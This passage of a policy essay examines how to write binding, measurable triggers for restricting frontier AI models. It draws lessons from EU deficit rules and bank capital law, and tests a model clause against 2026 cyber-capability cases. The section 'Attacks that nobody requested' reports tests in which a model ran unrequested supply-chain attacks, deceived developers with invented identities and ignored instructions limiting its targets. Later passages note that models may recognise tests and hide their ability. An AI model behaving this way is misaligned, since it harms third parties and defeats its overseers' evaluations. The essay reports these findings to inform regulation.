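up to a maximum of 0.5. The deposit could become a fine after two years. For a deficit of 4% it would be 0.3% of GDP, or about €6.5 billion for Germany in 2003.

The formula applied only after finance ministers, meeting as the Council, had voted for each step leading up to it. France and Germany both ran deficits of about 4% in 2003, and nobody seriously disputed that these were above 3%. That November the Commission recommended that the Council move both countries a step closer to penalties, but too few ministers voted in favour. The Council instead adopted conclusions that put both procedures "in abeyance".

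The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Council's conclusions because the Council had suspended the procedure in a way the rules did not provide for. But the court also held that the Commission could not challenge the failed vote itself. Ministers therefore had to follow the procedure, but could still stop it by not voting for the next step.

Governments then loosened the rules. Under the 1997 pact, a severe downturn generally excused a deficit above 3% only if GDP fell by at least 2% in a year, though there was some room to argue about smaller falls. A 2005 reform accepted any fall in GDP, or a long period of very low growth. It also expanded the "relevant factors" that officials had to consider, which came to include the cost of "the unification of Europe".

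After the euro debt crisis, a 2011 reform changed the voting so that a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. If a qualified majority is 65% of the votes, ministers with 36% can block a fine under the old system but need 65% under the new one.

The EU's reformed deficit rules made it hard for ministers to block a penalty but left the Commission free not to propose one. In 2016, the Council found that neither Spain nor Portugal had taken effective action on its deficit, which had been 5.1% of GDP in Spain and 4.4% in Portugal the previous year. The Commission then recommended fines of zero, which the rules allowed in exceptional circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country, and the Council agreed.

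In 2020 the EU suspended the normal adjustment requirements because of the pandemic, using an escape clause with no fixed end date. The suspension lasted until the end of 2023. A 2024 reform limits such suspensions to one year at a time and bases each country's obligations mainly on the growth of government spending, which ministers control more directly than the deficit. The 3% deficit limit remains, and in July 2024 the Council opened procedures against seven countries, including France.

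### Late metrics and waived consequences

A drafter can diagnose a failed trigger by checking whether the metric had crossed the threshold when officials needed to act. Silicon Valley Bank's metric had not, so enforcing the capital categories more strictly would have made no difference. France and Germany had already crossed their thresholds, and more timely statistics would not have produced a penalty.

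An AI law can fail in either way. Like bank capital, a trigger that counts confirmed attacks is late because the harm comes first. Shortening the agency's deadline from 30 days to three does not help the victims of the attack that met the trigger. A law with a broad public-interest exemption has the EU's problem, however good its capability test is.

The two remedies can also conflict. An earlier metric is usually less reliable, so it produces more false triggers and gives officials a better argument for being allowed to waive the restriction. A law can ease the conflict by using the early metric only to open investigations and leaving officials little power to waive the restriction once a more reliable metric is met. Congress adopted only part of this approach for banks, giving regulators separate powers over management and lending practices that they rarely used.

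### Routes back to discretion

**Non-exclusive lists.** A list of triggers binds officials very little if they may also act on grounds outside it, as they can under Article 6(5) of the EU–Mercosur regulation and the notice power in the chip rule. US bank law gives regulators narrower discretion. A regulator that finds a bank in an unsafe condition may treat it as if it were one category lower, after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but cannot move it into the critical category this way. An AI law could likewise let officials impose the restriction itself only when a listed trigger is met.

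Waivers based on phrases such as "public interest" and "relevant factors" let officials excuse almost anyone. Bank law is stricter. A regulator that wants to keep a critically undercapitalized bank open must document why this would work better and get the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures the deposits and so pays for a mistake. The decision lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average in the quarter that begins 270 days after it entered that category, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets four conditions, including positive net worth and a falling share of bad loans, and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable. An AI waiver could likewise require a second agency's consent, expire quickly and set stricter conditions for each renewal.

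**Control of the measurement.** In May 2008 IndyMac, a Californian savings bank, received $50 million from its parent company. Its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, let it record $18 million of that as if it had arrived by 31 March, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. This kept IndyMac in the well-capitalized category, so it did not need the FDIC's permission to accept deposits through brokers. The bank failed two months later. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) found backdating at six savings banks. In one case a senior official at the regulator had directed it, and in another the regulator objected but let the false figure stand.

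The same weakness appeared in the EU's rules in October 2009, when a new Greek government revised the expected deficit for that year from 3.7% to 12.5% of GDP. The EU responded by giving its statistical office, Eurostat, more power to audit national figures, and later allowed fines for misreporting. In 2015 it fined Spain about €19 million because the region of Valencia had misreported its spending. The next year it cancelled Spain's fine for the deficit itself. An AI law should bar both the developer and the deciding agency from changing a result once testing begins. If someone finds an error, the measurer should repeat the test and publish both results.

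**Choice of timing.** An agency can avoid a trigger by postponing the test, or catch a developer by testing an unfinished version. A company can also temporarily improve its figures for the measurement date. Some provisions of bank law reduce this problem by using quarterly averages instead of a single day's figure. For AI, the law should fix which version the agency tests and by when, and state what happens if the agency is late. Otherwise the agency can delay a release indefinitely by doing nothing. The law might, for example, let a developer release a model if 45 days pass without a result after it submits a complete application, provided it has not obstructed the test.

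Even with a fixed threshold, officials have discretion over what undefined words such as "model", "release" and "foreign user" cover. Examples often limit this discretion more than definitions do. A law could state that a fine-tuned copy counts as the same model, and that offering access to 500 business customers counts as a release. Where drafters cannot define a word completely, they can require the agency to answer a developer's written question within 20 days and make the answer binding on the agency.

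**Secret criteria.** If only officials know a criterion, nothing stops them from changing it for the next case. Hoefer warns that individual enforcement decisions can add up to a de facto rule before anyone has set out to write one. If the law publishes the threshold but keeps the test tasks secret, the agency can publish a cryptographic hash of the tasks beforehand. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file would produce a different code. A judge with the right clearance could later check the tasks against the hash to confirm that the agency did not alter them after seeing a result.

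The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had no exit condition and applied "until further notice". Under US bank law, a parent company guarantees that its undercapitalized bank will follow its recovery plan until the bank has been adequately capitalized, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters, so the company can work out when its guarantee ends. An AI restriction needs a similarly definite end. The developer should also have a right to a retest within a fixed time, because a numerical exit condition is useless if the agency can decline to measure.

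### Who measures, and who checks

Most of these answers depend on a measurer that neither the developer nor the deciding agency controls. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of AI companies disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Their proposal concerns private auditors, but a public laboratory needs protection too, since the minister who wants a restriction may also set the laboratory's budget. It would help if the laboratory had a multi-year budget and the minister could not dismiss its director over a result.

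Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings expire automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. This suits a finding that clears a model, because a new harness or a major update can make the finding obsolete. But if restrictions expired the same way, a developer could escape one with a trivial update, so a restriction should continue until the new version has passed the test.

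The Cato Institute worries that "voluntary" government standards, disclosure duties and aggressive outside audits could together push developers to narrow the lawful speech their models produce. This is a good reason to limit the measurer to the named test, since a laboratory that measures attacks on a practice network does not need to judge a model's political answers.

Publication lets outsiders check whoever did the measuring, but duties to publish can raise legal problems. The developer xAI has challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires disclosures about training data, as compelled speech. Lawfare reports that a federal judge refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026 but cautioned that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The case is on appeal. A law that has the agency publish its own test results, leaving out trade secrets, should be less open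 to this objection than one that makes a developer describe its model.

Written reasons are useful only if the law specifies what they must contain. For a numerical trigger, they should give the model version tested, the number of runs, every result, any departure from the protocol and the figure compared with the threshold. Competing developers could then see whether the agency treated their models the same way.

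Equal treatment needs a separate rule, because an agency can apply a trigger correctly to one developer and never test the others. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive financial help or extra time. In 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, explained leniency towards France's deficit by saying "because it is France". An AI law can require the agency to test all models above a set level of training compute within the same period, and to restrict every one that meets the trigger. A developer whose model was restricted for scoring 20 out of 40 could then object if a rival that scored 24 stayed on sale.

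Drafters in the United States cannot assume that courts will be able to review the agency's decision. ECRA, the law behind the June letter, exempts Commerce's export-control functions from the general statute on judicial review of agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims and argue that officials exceeded their powers. A new law should therefore explicitly provide for review and set a deadline for the court. Ten days might be enough, since the judge would only need to check the protocol and the count.

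Bank law also requires reviews that can catch missed triggers, which nobody has an interest in taking to court. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general must investigate how the regulator supervised the bank and report within six months. The public can request the report. After a serious attack carried out with an unrestricted AI model, a similar review could determine whether the metric responded too late, the threshold was too high or the agency acted too slowly.

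### Licensing and free speech

American courts limit official discretion over speech for reasons specific to that field. In 1963 officials in Birmingham, Alabama, arrested the civil rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth for marching without a permit. The city could refuse permits for reasons such as "public welfare", "decency" or "convenience". In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a law requiring a licence for speech is unconstitutional without "narrow, objective, and definite standards" to guide officials. Vague standards let officials suppress speech they dislike and make it hard to prove in court that they did.

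Requiring written reasons does not by itself limit discretion. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let the mayor decide who could place newspaper racks on public property. The mayor had to give reasons for refusing a permit, but could say only that the permit was not in the public interest. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Court also required that officials decide quickly, that a court be able to review the decision promptly, and that the censor bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

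Courts have not settled whether these rules cover AI models. If they do, a licence requirement based on "unacceptable risk" would be very hard to defend. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls on encryption software, which let officials refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. A federal appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, treating his source code as expression and the licensing scheme as an unlawful restraint on it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the controls before the court could rule again. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

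Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from source code because they function mainly as instructions for machines. The distinction is strong because a programmer can learn how a method works by reading source code, but nobody can learn much by reading billions of numerical parameters. However, researchers do study and modify published weights, so weights also carry some information between people.

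An essay in Lawfare argues that general AI systems are tools for composing, transmitting or refining human expression, or for purposes that involve no expression, such as designing proteins. It argues that such tools have some constitutional protection, but less than speech itself. On this view, a ban on AI systems that criticize the government would be unlawful, but SB 1047, a California safety bill for frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024, should have survived a challenge.

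Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, is much more sceptical of regulation. He argues that most current proposals restrict speech because of its content and would fail the strictest form of court review. His examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. A trigger based on completing an attack on a practice network is easier to defend than one based on written answers about biology, which comes closer to regulating content. The attack trigger concerns what a model can do to a computer and applies whatever opinions the model expresses.

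*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for model weights, although it accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible for drafters because the protections largely match what a good numerical trigger needs anyway, and a law that includes them is more likely to survive if a court later decides that weights are speech. A numerical threshold makes the standard more definite, but adding a public-interest override would restore the discretion that the Court rejected in *Lakewood*.

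### Unforeseen dangers and the emergency override

The most serious objection to binding triggers is that a fixed list covers only the dangers its drafters imagined. Suppose a law has triggers for network attacks and biological weapons, and testers discover a model that can take over payment systems by impersonating bank staff on the telephone. The model might score only 10% on every listed test, so an official who saw the danger would have to leave it on sale unless the law gave them discretion to restrict it immediately.

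A published list may also help adversaries. If developers aim just below a threshold, as chip makers did with export limits, a hostile government could look for those models because they would be capable and available. Keeping the test tasks secret and replacing them regularly makes it harder to aim for a particular score, but the kinds of danger the law covers would still be public.

The usual reply is to add an emergency override that lapses unless a measured finding or a legislative vote confirms it. The case for a short override is strong because a brief restriction costs much less than a long one. Suppose a suspension costs a developer and its customers $2 million a day and, if the danger is real, would prevent a single attack causing $1 billion in damage. A 14-day suspension costs $28 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2.8%. A year-long suspension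 costs $730 million, so that chance would have to exceed 73%. Officials can therefore reasonably impose a short suspension on a credible warning, but they need much better evidence to extend it.

Fourteen days should often be enough to measure a danger for which a test already exists. METR had ten business days, or two weeks, to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5, although it used five tasks and a binding test would need more runs. The developer would have to provide access immediately, and any days lost because the developer obstructed the test should not count towards the limit.

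Many emergency powers are too easy to renew. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president must renew an emergency every year, but presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution, as Donald Trump did in 2019 over the southern border. An override for AI should therefore end automatically unless someone other than its issuer decides to extend it. The law must also forbid a second override on the same evidence, or an agency could keep issuing new 14-day orders.

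An agency might also switch to another law when its time runs out, as the Trump administration did when its Section 122 tariffs expired. The drafter can reduce this risk by making the new procedure the only way to restrict a model because of its capabilities, while leaving export powers intact for other purposes, such as sanctions on a named buyer. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the time limit by sending an is-informed letter.

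The override works least well against unforeseen dangers, which are the reason for having it. There may be no test for such a danger, and two weeks is little time to design one. The legislature may also be in recess or unable to agree. A dangerous model may therefore go back on sale when the override lapses.

A single extension could cover part of this gap. Within the first 14 days, the agency would have to publish a provisional metric and threshold for the new danger, and the independent measurer would have to reproduce at least one harmful demonstration. The restriction could then continue for up to 90 days, for every model that meets the provisional trigger, while the legislature decides whether to add that trigger to the law. A vague fear would not qualify, because the measurer would have nothing to reproduce. The provisional threshold would be rough, but developers could see it and a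 court could check that the agency applied it equally.

A longer first period may be justified before a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. For a hosted model, the agency can impose a new restriction if better evidence appears after the override has lapsed, so the harm is limited to what happens in between, though it could still be serious. A legislature that adopts the time limit accepts some risk of a missed trigger to prevent an emergency power from becoming permanent.

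## A model clause, drafted and tested on real cases

The clause below is invented for illustration. It restricts AI models that can break into well-defended computer networks. Other dangers would need separate clauses.

> 1. Definitions. A "model" is a set of weights and everything that anyone later trains from them. A "version" is one state of those weights. "Release" means giving anyone except the developer's own staff hosted access to a version or a copy of its weights, whatever their nationality. "Protections" are the filters, refusals and monitoring that limit misuse. The "Laboratory" is a public testing body that takes no instructions from developers or the Agency.
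>
> 2. Scope. At least 60 days before it first releases any version of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, a developer must notify the Agency and give the Laboratory access to that version with its protections on and off.
>
> 3. Presumption. Within 30 days of the notice, the Laboratory must run the version 40 times with its protections off: four times on each of ten practice networks, with up to 200 million tokens a run and no internet connection. A run succeeds if the version takes administrative control of the network. If the successes reach line A of the table, the developer may not release the version until the Agency has decided under paragraph 4, unless the developer shows that the Laboratory departed from its published protocol.
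>
> 4. Restriction. Within another 25 days, a second Laboratory team must make 40 more runs. Outside specialists must also spend 500 hours trying to make the version complete 100 listed attack tasks with its protections on, with up to 50 attempts at each. If the successes in all 80 runs reach line B and the specialists complete two or more tasks, the Agency must within five days limit release to hosted access for organizations on a public register of network defenders. If the developer intends to publish the weights, line B alone is enough to forbid publication.
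>
> 5. New evidence. Anyone may report a way around a released version's protections. If the version has reached line B and the Laboratory reproduces the bypass on two or more listed tasks within ten days, the Agency must impose the restriction the next day.
>
> 6. Exit. The Laboratory must finish a retest within 30 days of a developer's request. The Agency must lift the restriction the next day if the successes fall to line C or if, for hosted access, the specialists complete none of 100 new tasks. A restriction ends after 12 months unless the Laboratory repeats the finding.
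>
> 7. Emergency. The Agency may suspend a release for up to 14 days by publishing an order that names the danger and the test that would confirm it. The order ends at once if the test does not confirm the danger. The Agency may extend the order once, by up to 90 days, if the Laboratory reproduces a harmful demonstration. It may not issue another order on the same evidence.
>
> 8. Limits. No official may restrict a model for its capabilities under any other law. If the Laboratory misses a deadline and the developer did not cause the delay, the developer may release the version. The Laboratory must replace the practice networks every year. This clause expires after three years.

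| Line | Hosted access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| A: presumption, first 40 runs | 18 or more | 13 or more |
| B: restriction, all 80 runs | 36 or more | 26 or more |
| C: exit, 40 new runs | 12 or fewer | 12 or fewer |

### The reasons for each choice

The definition of release ignores nationality because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones in June 2026. Paragraph 2 uses the EU's compute figure, but only to trigger a test. Sixty days is a long wait for a software company, but OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days apart, so it could have complied without changing the timing of those releases. Developers can improve their filters at any time, because a filter is not part of the weights.

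The first test is run with the protections off because a filter may later fail, while the model's ability remains. The second is run with them on because customers use the model that way. The specialists' limit of one completed task in 100 may be too strict. In December 2025, the British government's science department (DSIT) reported that the AI Security Institute's experts needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from minutes for earlier models, and that every system tested could be bypassed (DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Specialists with 500 hours would probably have defeated all of them. The limit could therefore keep every sufficiently capable model off the public market for a time, and a legislature should know this before adopting it.

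Using ten networks makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one. The token limit is high because AISI has found that raising the cap on a model's computation changes its measured capability. The internet connection is off for safety. During a routine cyber evaluation in the summer of 2026, AISI made 122 runs with seven models and found that some of the agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

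The table gives counts so that nobody has to choose a statistical method afterwards. For hosted access, the clause in effect uses the lower confidence bound on the success rate, which puts the burden of proof on the Agency. That bound is 29% for 18 successes in 40 and about 34% for 36 in 80. For weights, the burden shifts towards the developer because publication is irreversible. Even 12 successes, the most that line A allows, are compatible with a true rate of 47%.

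Line C is lower than line A so that a model near the cut-off does not go on and off the market by chance. The default in paragraph 8 stops the Agency from blocking a release by delaying the test, and the ban on using other laws stops it from avoiding the clause. The expiry date forces legislators to review the results.

These tests are affordable. On Zero Energy, AISI's newest practice network, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that rate, 80 runs would cost about $34,000, and four runs in succession on each of ten networks would take about a week. Building the networks is the larger expense. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, so replacing ten such networks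 a year would occupy about four teams full time.

### A letter, a list entry or a statute

Enacting the whole clause would require a statute, because the clause creates a laboratory, covers domestic users and takes powers away from existing agencies. A US official who cannot wait for Congress has two quicker tools in export law. One is the is-informed letter, which can take effect within hours but binds only one company and need not include a criterion.

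The other is an entry in the public list of controlled items. BIS created the 0Y521 category in 2012 for items that deserve control but do not fit an existing entry. The Y stands for the letter for the type of item, such as D for software or E for technology. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. In January 2020, BIS used the category to control software that trains neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images.

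In a July 2026 article on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown suggested this category but proposed no specific parameters. An entry could cover, for instance, "a model that takes control of the network in 36 or more of 80 runs under the published protocol". The entry would apply to every developer, and each could test its own model against it.

Officials can publish a criterion quickly once they have agreed on it. BIS (2026) announced its chip rule on 15 November, and the rule took effect four days later. The public can still comment until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review.

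But a list entry has gaps that the drafter cannot close:

- It controls exports, so a developer that cannot check its users' nationality would again have to withdraw the model from everyone.
- BIS may lack power over hosted access. WilmerHale note that BIS itself had pressed Congress to pass the bill that would grant it, the Remote Access Security Act.
- The export regulations exclude widely published software, as the Harvard Law Review points out, so a developer might escape the entry by publishing its model.
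- BIS would have to decide what a model is. By law, "technology" is information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown observe that the June letter did not identify any such item.
- BIS could keep sending letters about models that do not meet the entry.

A 0Y521 entry would therefore be most useful as a one-year stopgap while Congress considers a statute. It would still be much better than a letter, because a developer could read it before deciding whether to release a model.

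### Fable 5 in June 2026

Claude Fable 5 almost certainly took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, since more than 30 models had passed that figure a year earlier. Anthropic would have had to notify the Agency by 10 April to release it on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so one test with the protections off would have covered both.

Nobody has published the result of such a test for Mythos 5. The nearest substitute is AISI's 32-step network attack. The two checkpoints of the earlier Mythos Preview completed it in nine of 20 runs between them, or 45%, which is exactly the rate in line A. Mythos 5 is later and stronger, so it would probably have met the presumption on similar networks, though results from one network are weak evidence of how it would perform on ten.

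The release would then have depended on the protections. Anthropic said testers had found no universal jailbreak, but the clause counts the listed tasks that specialists complete by any method. A narrow jailbreak that unlocked two of those tasks would have triggered a restriction, and Anthropic would object to that, as it did in June.

Suppose, however, that Fable 5 had passed and that Amazon's report reached the Laboratory on 12 June. The Agency could have suspended the model that day under paragraph 7, and the Laboratory would have had until 22 June to reproduce the bypass. If the Laboratory had failed, Fable 5 would have returned eight days before the government withdrew its controls. If it had succeeded, the restriction would have lasted until a retest in which the specialists completed no tasks, perhaps not until late July. In that case the clause would have kept Fable 5 offline for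 longer than Commerce did, but Anthropic would have known what it had to achieve. The outcome depends on how many prohibited tasks Amazon's technique unlocked, and that figure is missing.

The government would object that the clause does not cover part of its reported concern, that a China-linked group had obtained access. That danger comes from a particular user, so a control on that user would address it better than a restriction on the model.

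Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objects to restricting the models at all, arguing that similar capabilities were increasingly available elsewhere. It notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's attack in two of ten runs, against three for Mythos Preview. The clause addresses this by applying the same figures to every developer. Both success rates, if they held over 40 runs, would fall well below line A. The essay also describes Chinese open models released that week as comparable, but AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

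### GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI published its warning about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on 7 August. If it had notified the Agency that day, it could have released the model on 6 October at the earliest, 33 days later than it did. OpenAI could have given notice sooner based on the compute figure, before it had tested the model's hacking skills.

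Whether Astra would have met the presumption depends on the practice networks. OpenAI reported that the model had built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, tried Astra on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra left most of the Medium and Hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the Elite tier.

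In December, AISI published its results on Zero Energy, which also has no planted route for the attacker. Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in all 12, while Sol failed every time (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Astra would have triggered the presumption under a law based on Zero Energy, but not under one based on Irregular's hardest tier.

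However, AISI's 11 successes could not have triggered it under this clause. They all come from one network, so they may be little more informative than three independent runs. A router was also misconfigured, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The Laboratory would have to repair the network and repeat the runs. Help Net Security lists other conditions that made the attack easier: the network had automated defences but no security team, one of the standard Windows protections was off, and the software lacked the latest patches. These conditions don't invalidate the test, but the protocol should specify each setting so that nobody can adjust the difficulty for a particular model.

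If Astra did reach line B, its public release would have depended on the 100-task test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results were obtained with safeguards disabled and do not reflect performance with them on, so the most important figure for the final decision is missing in this case too.

#### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI also examined how Astra behaves when nobody has asked it to attack outside targets. Before the release, AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise in which a second AI system simulated the whole environment, including the internet. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber filters were off so that testers could see what the model would attempt.

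In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. It still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to allow only listed local targets, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

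The model clause excludes these results because it measures whether a model can carry out an attack when told to, and they show how often a model attacks without being told to. The 29.2% here and the 45% in line A are therefore not comparable. OpenAI lists malicious users and unauthorized action by the model as separate routes to harm, and each needs its own trigger.

A trigger for unrequested attacks would be hard to write for now, because the two available tests rank the models in opposite order. A rule with a 20% threshold would have restricted Sol based on OpenAI's test (48% for Sol, none for Astra) and Astra based on AISI's. The tests used different scenarios, so both results may be accurate. AISI says the main limitation of its test is that Astra may have noticed the environment was simulated and behaved differently as a result. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open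 Source Maintainers in Testing*, published by the software security company Socket, criticizes OpenAI for leaving the outside findings out of its launch announcement, though they appear in its system card.

Under the clause, the Agency could have used the finding to issue a 14-day emergency order. The order would name a confirming test, which would be to repeat the simulation with the filters on, and it would end if the filters stopped the attacks. OpenAI would object to losing two weeks over simulated behaviour that its filters are designed to block. Network defenders would object more to paragraph 4, because a company not on the register could not use Astra to find its own weaknesses.

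### A release that nobody can undo

On 13 June, the day after Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone download and use them (Lawfare). In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once its weights are published, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

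For a domestic developer, the clause applies at publication, which is a chokepoint. It disregards protections because a user with the weights can remove outside filters and train away refusals. Protections inside the weights might last longer. AISI tested open protein models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data, and found that the omission was effective but not necessarily durable against further training. A developer could reasonably ask for an exception if its protections survived such training, and a later version of the clause could define a test for that.

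GLM-5.2 would probably have stayed below line B, because it performed like closed models from around the start of 2026. But no public body has run it on ten networks, and the table's limits for weights are strict. A model with a true success rate of 30%, which the clause treats as harmless for hosted access, would have a 42% chance of reaching line A for weights. Much of the harm from these false triggers would fall on researchers who study open models.

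A national law also could not have stopped Z.ai from publishing the model in China. It could have barred domestic cloud companies from hosting it, but that would inconvenience ordinary businesses more than a determined attacker with their own hardware. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that restrictions on American models help Chinese developers of cheap open models that are close in capability, and this clause would add to that effect.

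The restriction can give defenders time to repair their systems, so a legislature that adopts the clause should also fund the repairs. If the gap remains at four to seven months, open models will match the September version of Astra between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough, and the gap has been shrinking from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025.

### Attacking the clause

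A hostile official would start with paragraph 7. The Agency may not issue a second order on the same evidence, but people find new jailbreaks all the time, and each one is new evidence. The official could name a slow test each time, so that every order ran its full 14 days. Twenty-six orders in a row would then keep a model offline for a year without a confirmed result.

If that failed, the official could admit only friendly companies to the register of defenders, or cut the Laboratory's budget. Budget cuts could make the Laboratory miss its deadlines, and every model would then go through, including those of a developer the official favoured. Published criteria for the register and a budget set for several years would make both tactics harder.

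A developer trying to evade the clause would look first at paragraph 2. It could keep a large model for internal use and release a small one distilled from it, which might stay far below 10²⁵ FLOP. It could also send the Laboratory a weaker version than the one it planned to sell, or refuse access and dispute the clause in court until the product was out of date.

These attacks justify two revisions. The first widens the scope and makes obstruction costly:

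> 2. Scope (revised). A developer must give the notice and access described above for any version of a model that (a) took 10²⁵ FLOP or more to train, or (b) took 10²³ FLOP or more to train and completes at least 40% of the tasks in the Laboratory's published screen. The developer must run the screen and submit every result. If the developer refuses access to a version, or releases a version other than the one it submitted, the Agency must treat that version as having reached line B.

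The screen could resemble AISI's set of 95 short cyber tasks. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6% (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). A 40% threshold would bring all four into scope, whatever their training compute, which is acceptable because the screen leads only to a fuller test. The penalty for refusing access is modelled on the presumption of knowledge that Katten describes in the November chip rule.

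The second revision limits emergency orders by their total length, so that officials gain nothing by relabelling the evidence:

> 7. Emergency (added sentence). Emergency orders on all versions of one model may not total more than 28 days in any 12 months, except for an extension based on a demonstration the Laboratory has reproduced.

This could leave the Agency unable to act quickly on a third serious warning in the same year, because it would first have to persuade the Laboratory to reproduce the danger, which may take days.

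Revising the text will not stop a model from recognizing the test and hiding its ability in all 80 runs. The problem is getting worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. The Laboratory can make its networks more realistic and study how a model reasons during the runs.

### A checklist for judging a draft trigger

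- Give the draft and one set of test results to two people who have not spoken to each other. Do they agree on whether the restriction applies?
- Can the metric rise without the danger rising, or stay low while the danger grows?
- Which version does the law test, with which protections, which harness and how much computation?
- Can anyone measure the metric before the harm occurs?
- Which of last year's models would the trigger have restricted, and would the legislature defend that list?
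- How many false and missed triggers did the drafters accept, and did they write down why?
- Does uncertainty count for the developer or against it, and does that change when a release is irreversible?
- Who measures, who pays them, and can the developer or the deciding agency block or alter the result?
- What happens if the measurer is late or finds a fault in its own test?
- Underline every "may", "significant", "appropriate" and "unacceptable". Could a number, an example or a second decision-maker replace it?
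- What is the cheapest way for a developer to get below the threshold without making the model safer?
- Can an official impose the same restriction under another law?
- Can the developer work out today what would end the restriction, and can it demand a retest?
- How long can an official act alone on a danger that the law does not list?
- When will the test be out of date, and how will its replacement keep the same standard?
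- Can a court check the result while the answer still matters to the developer and its customers?
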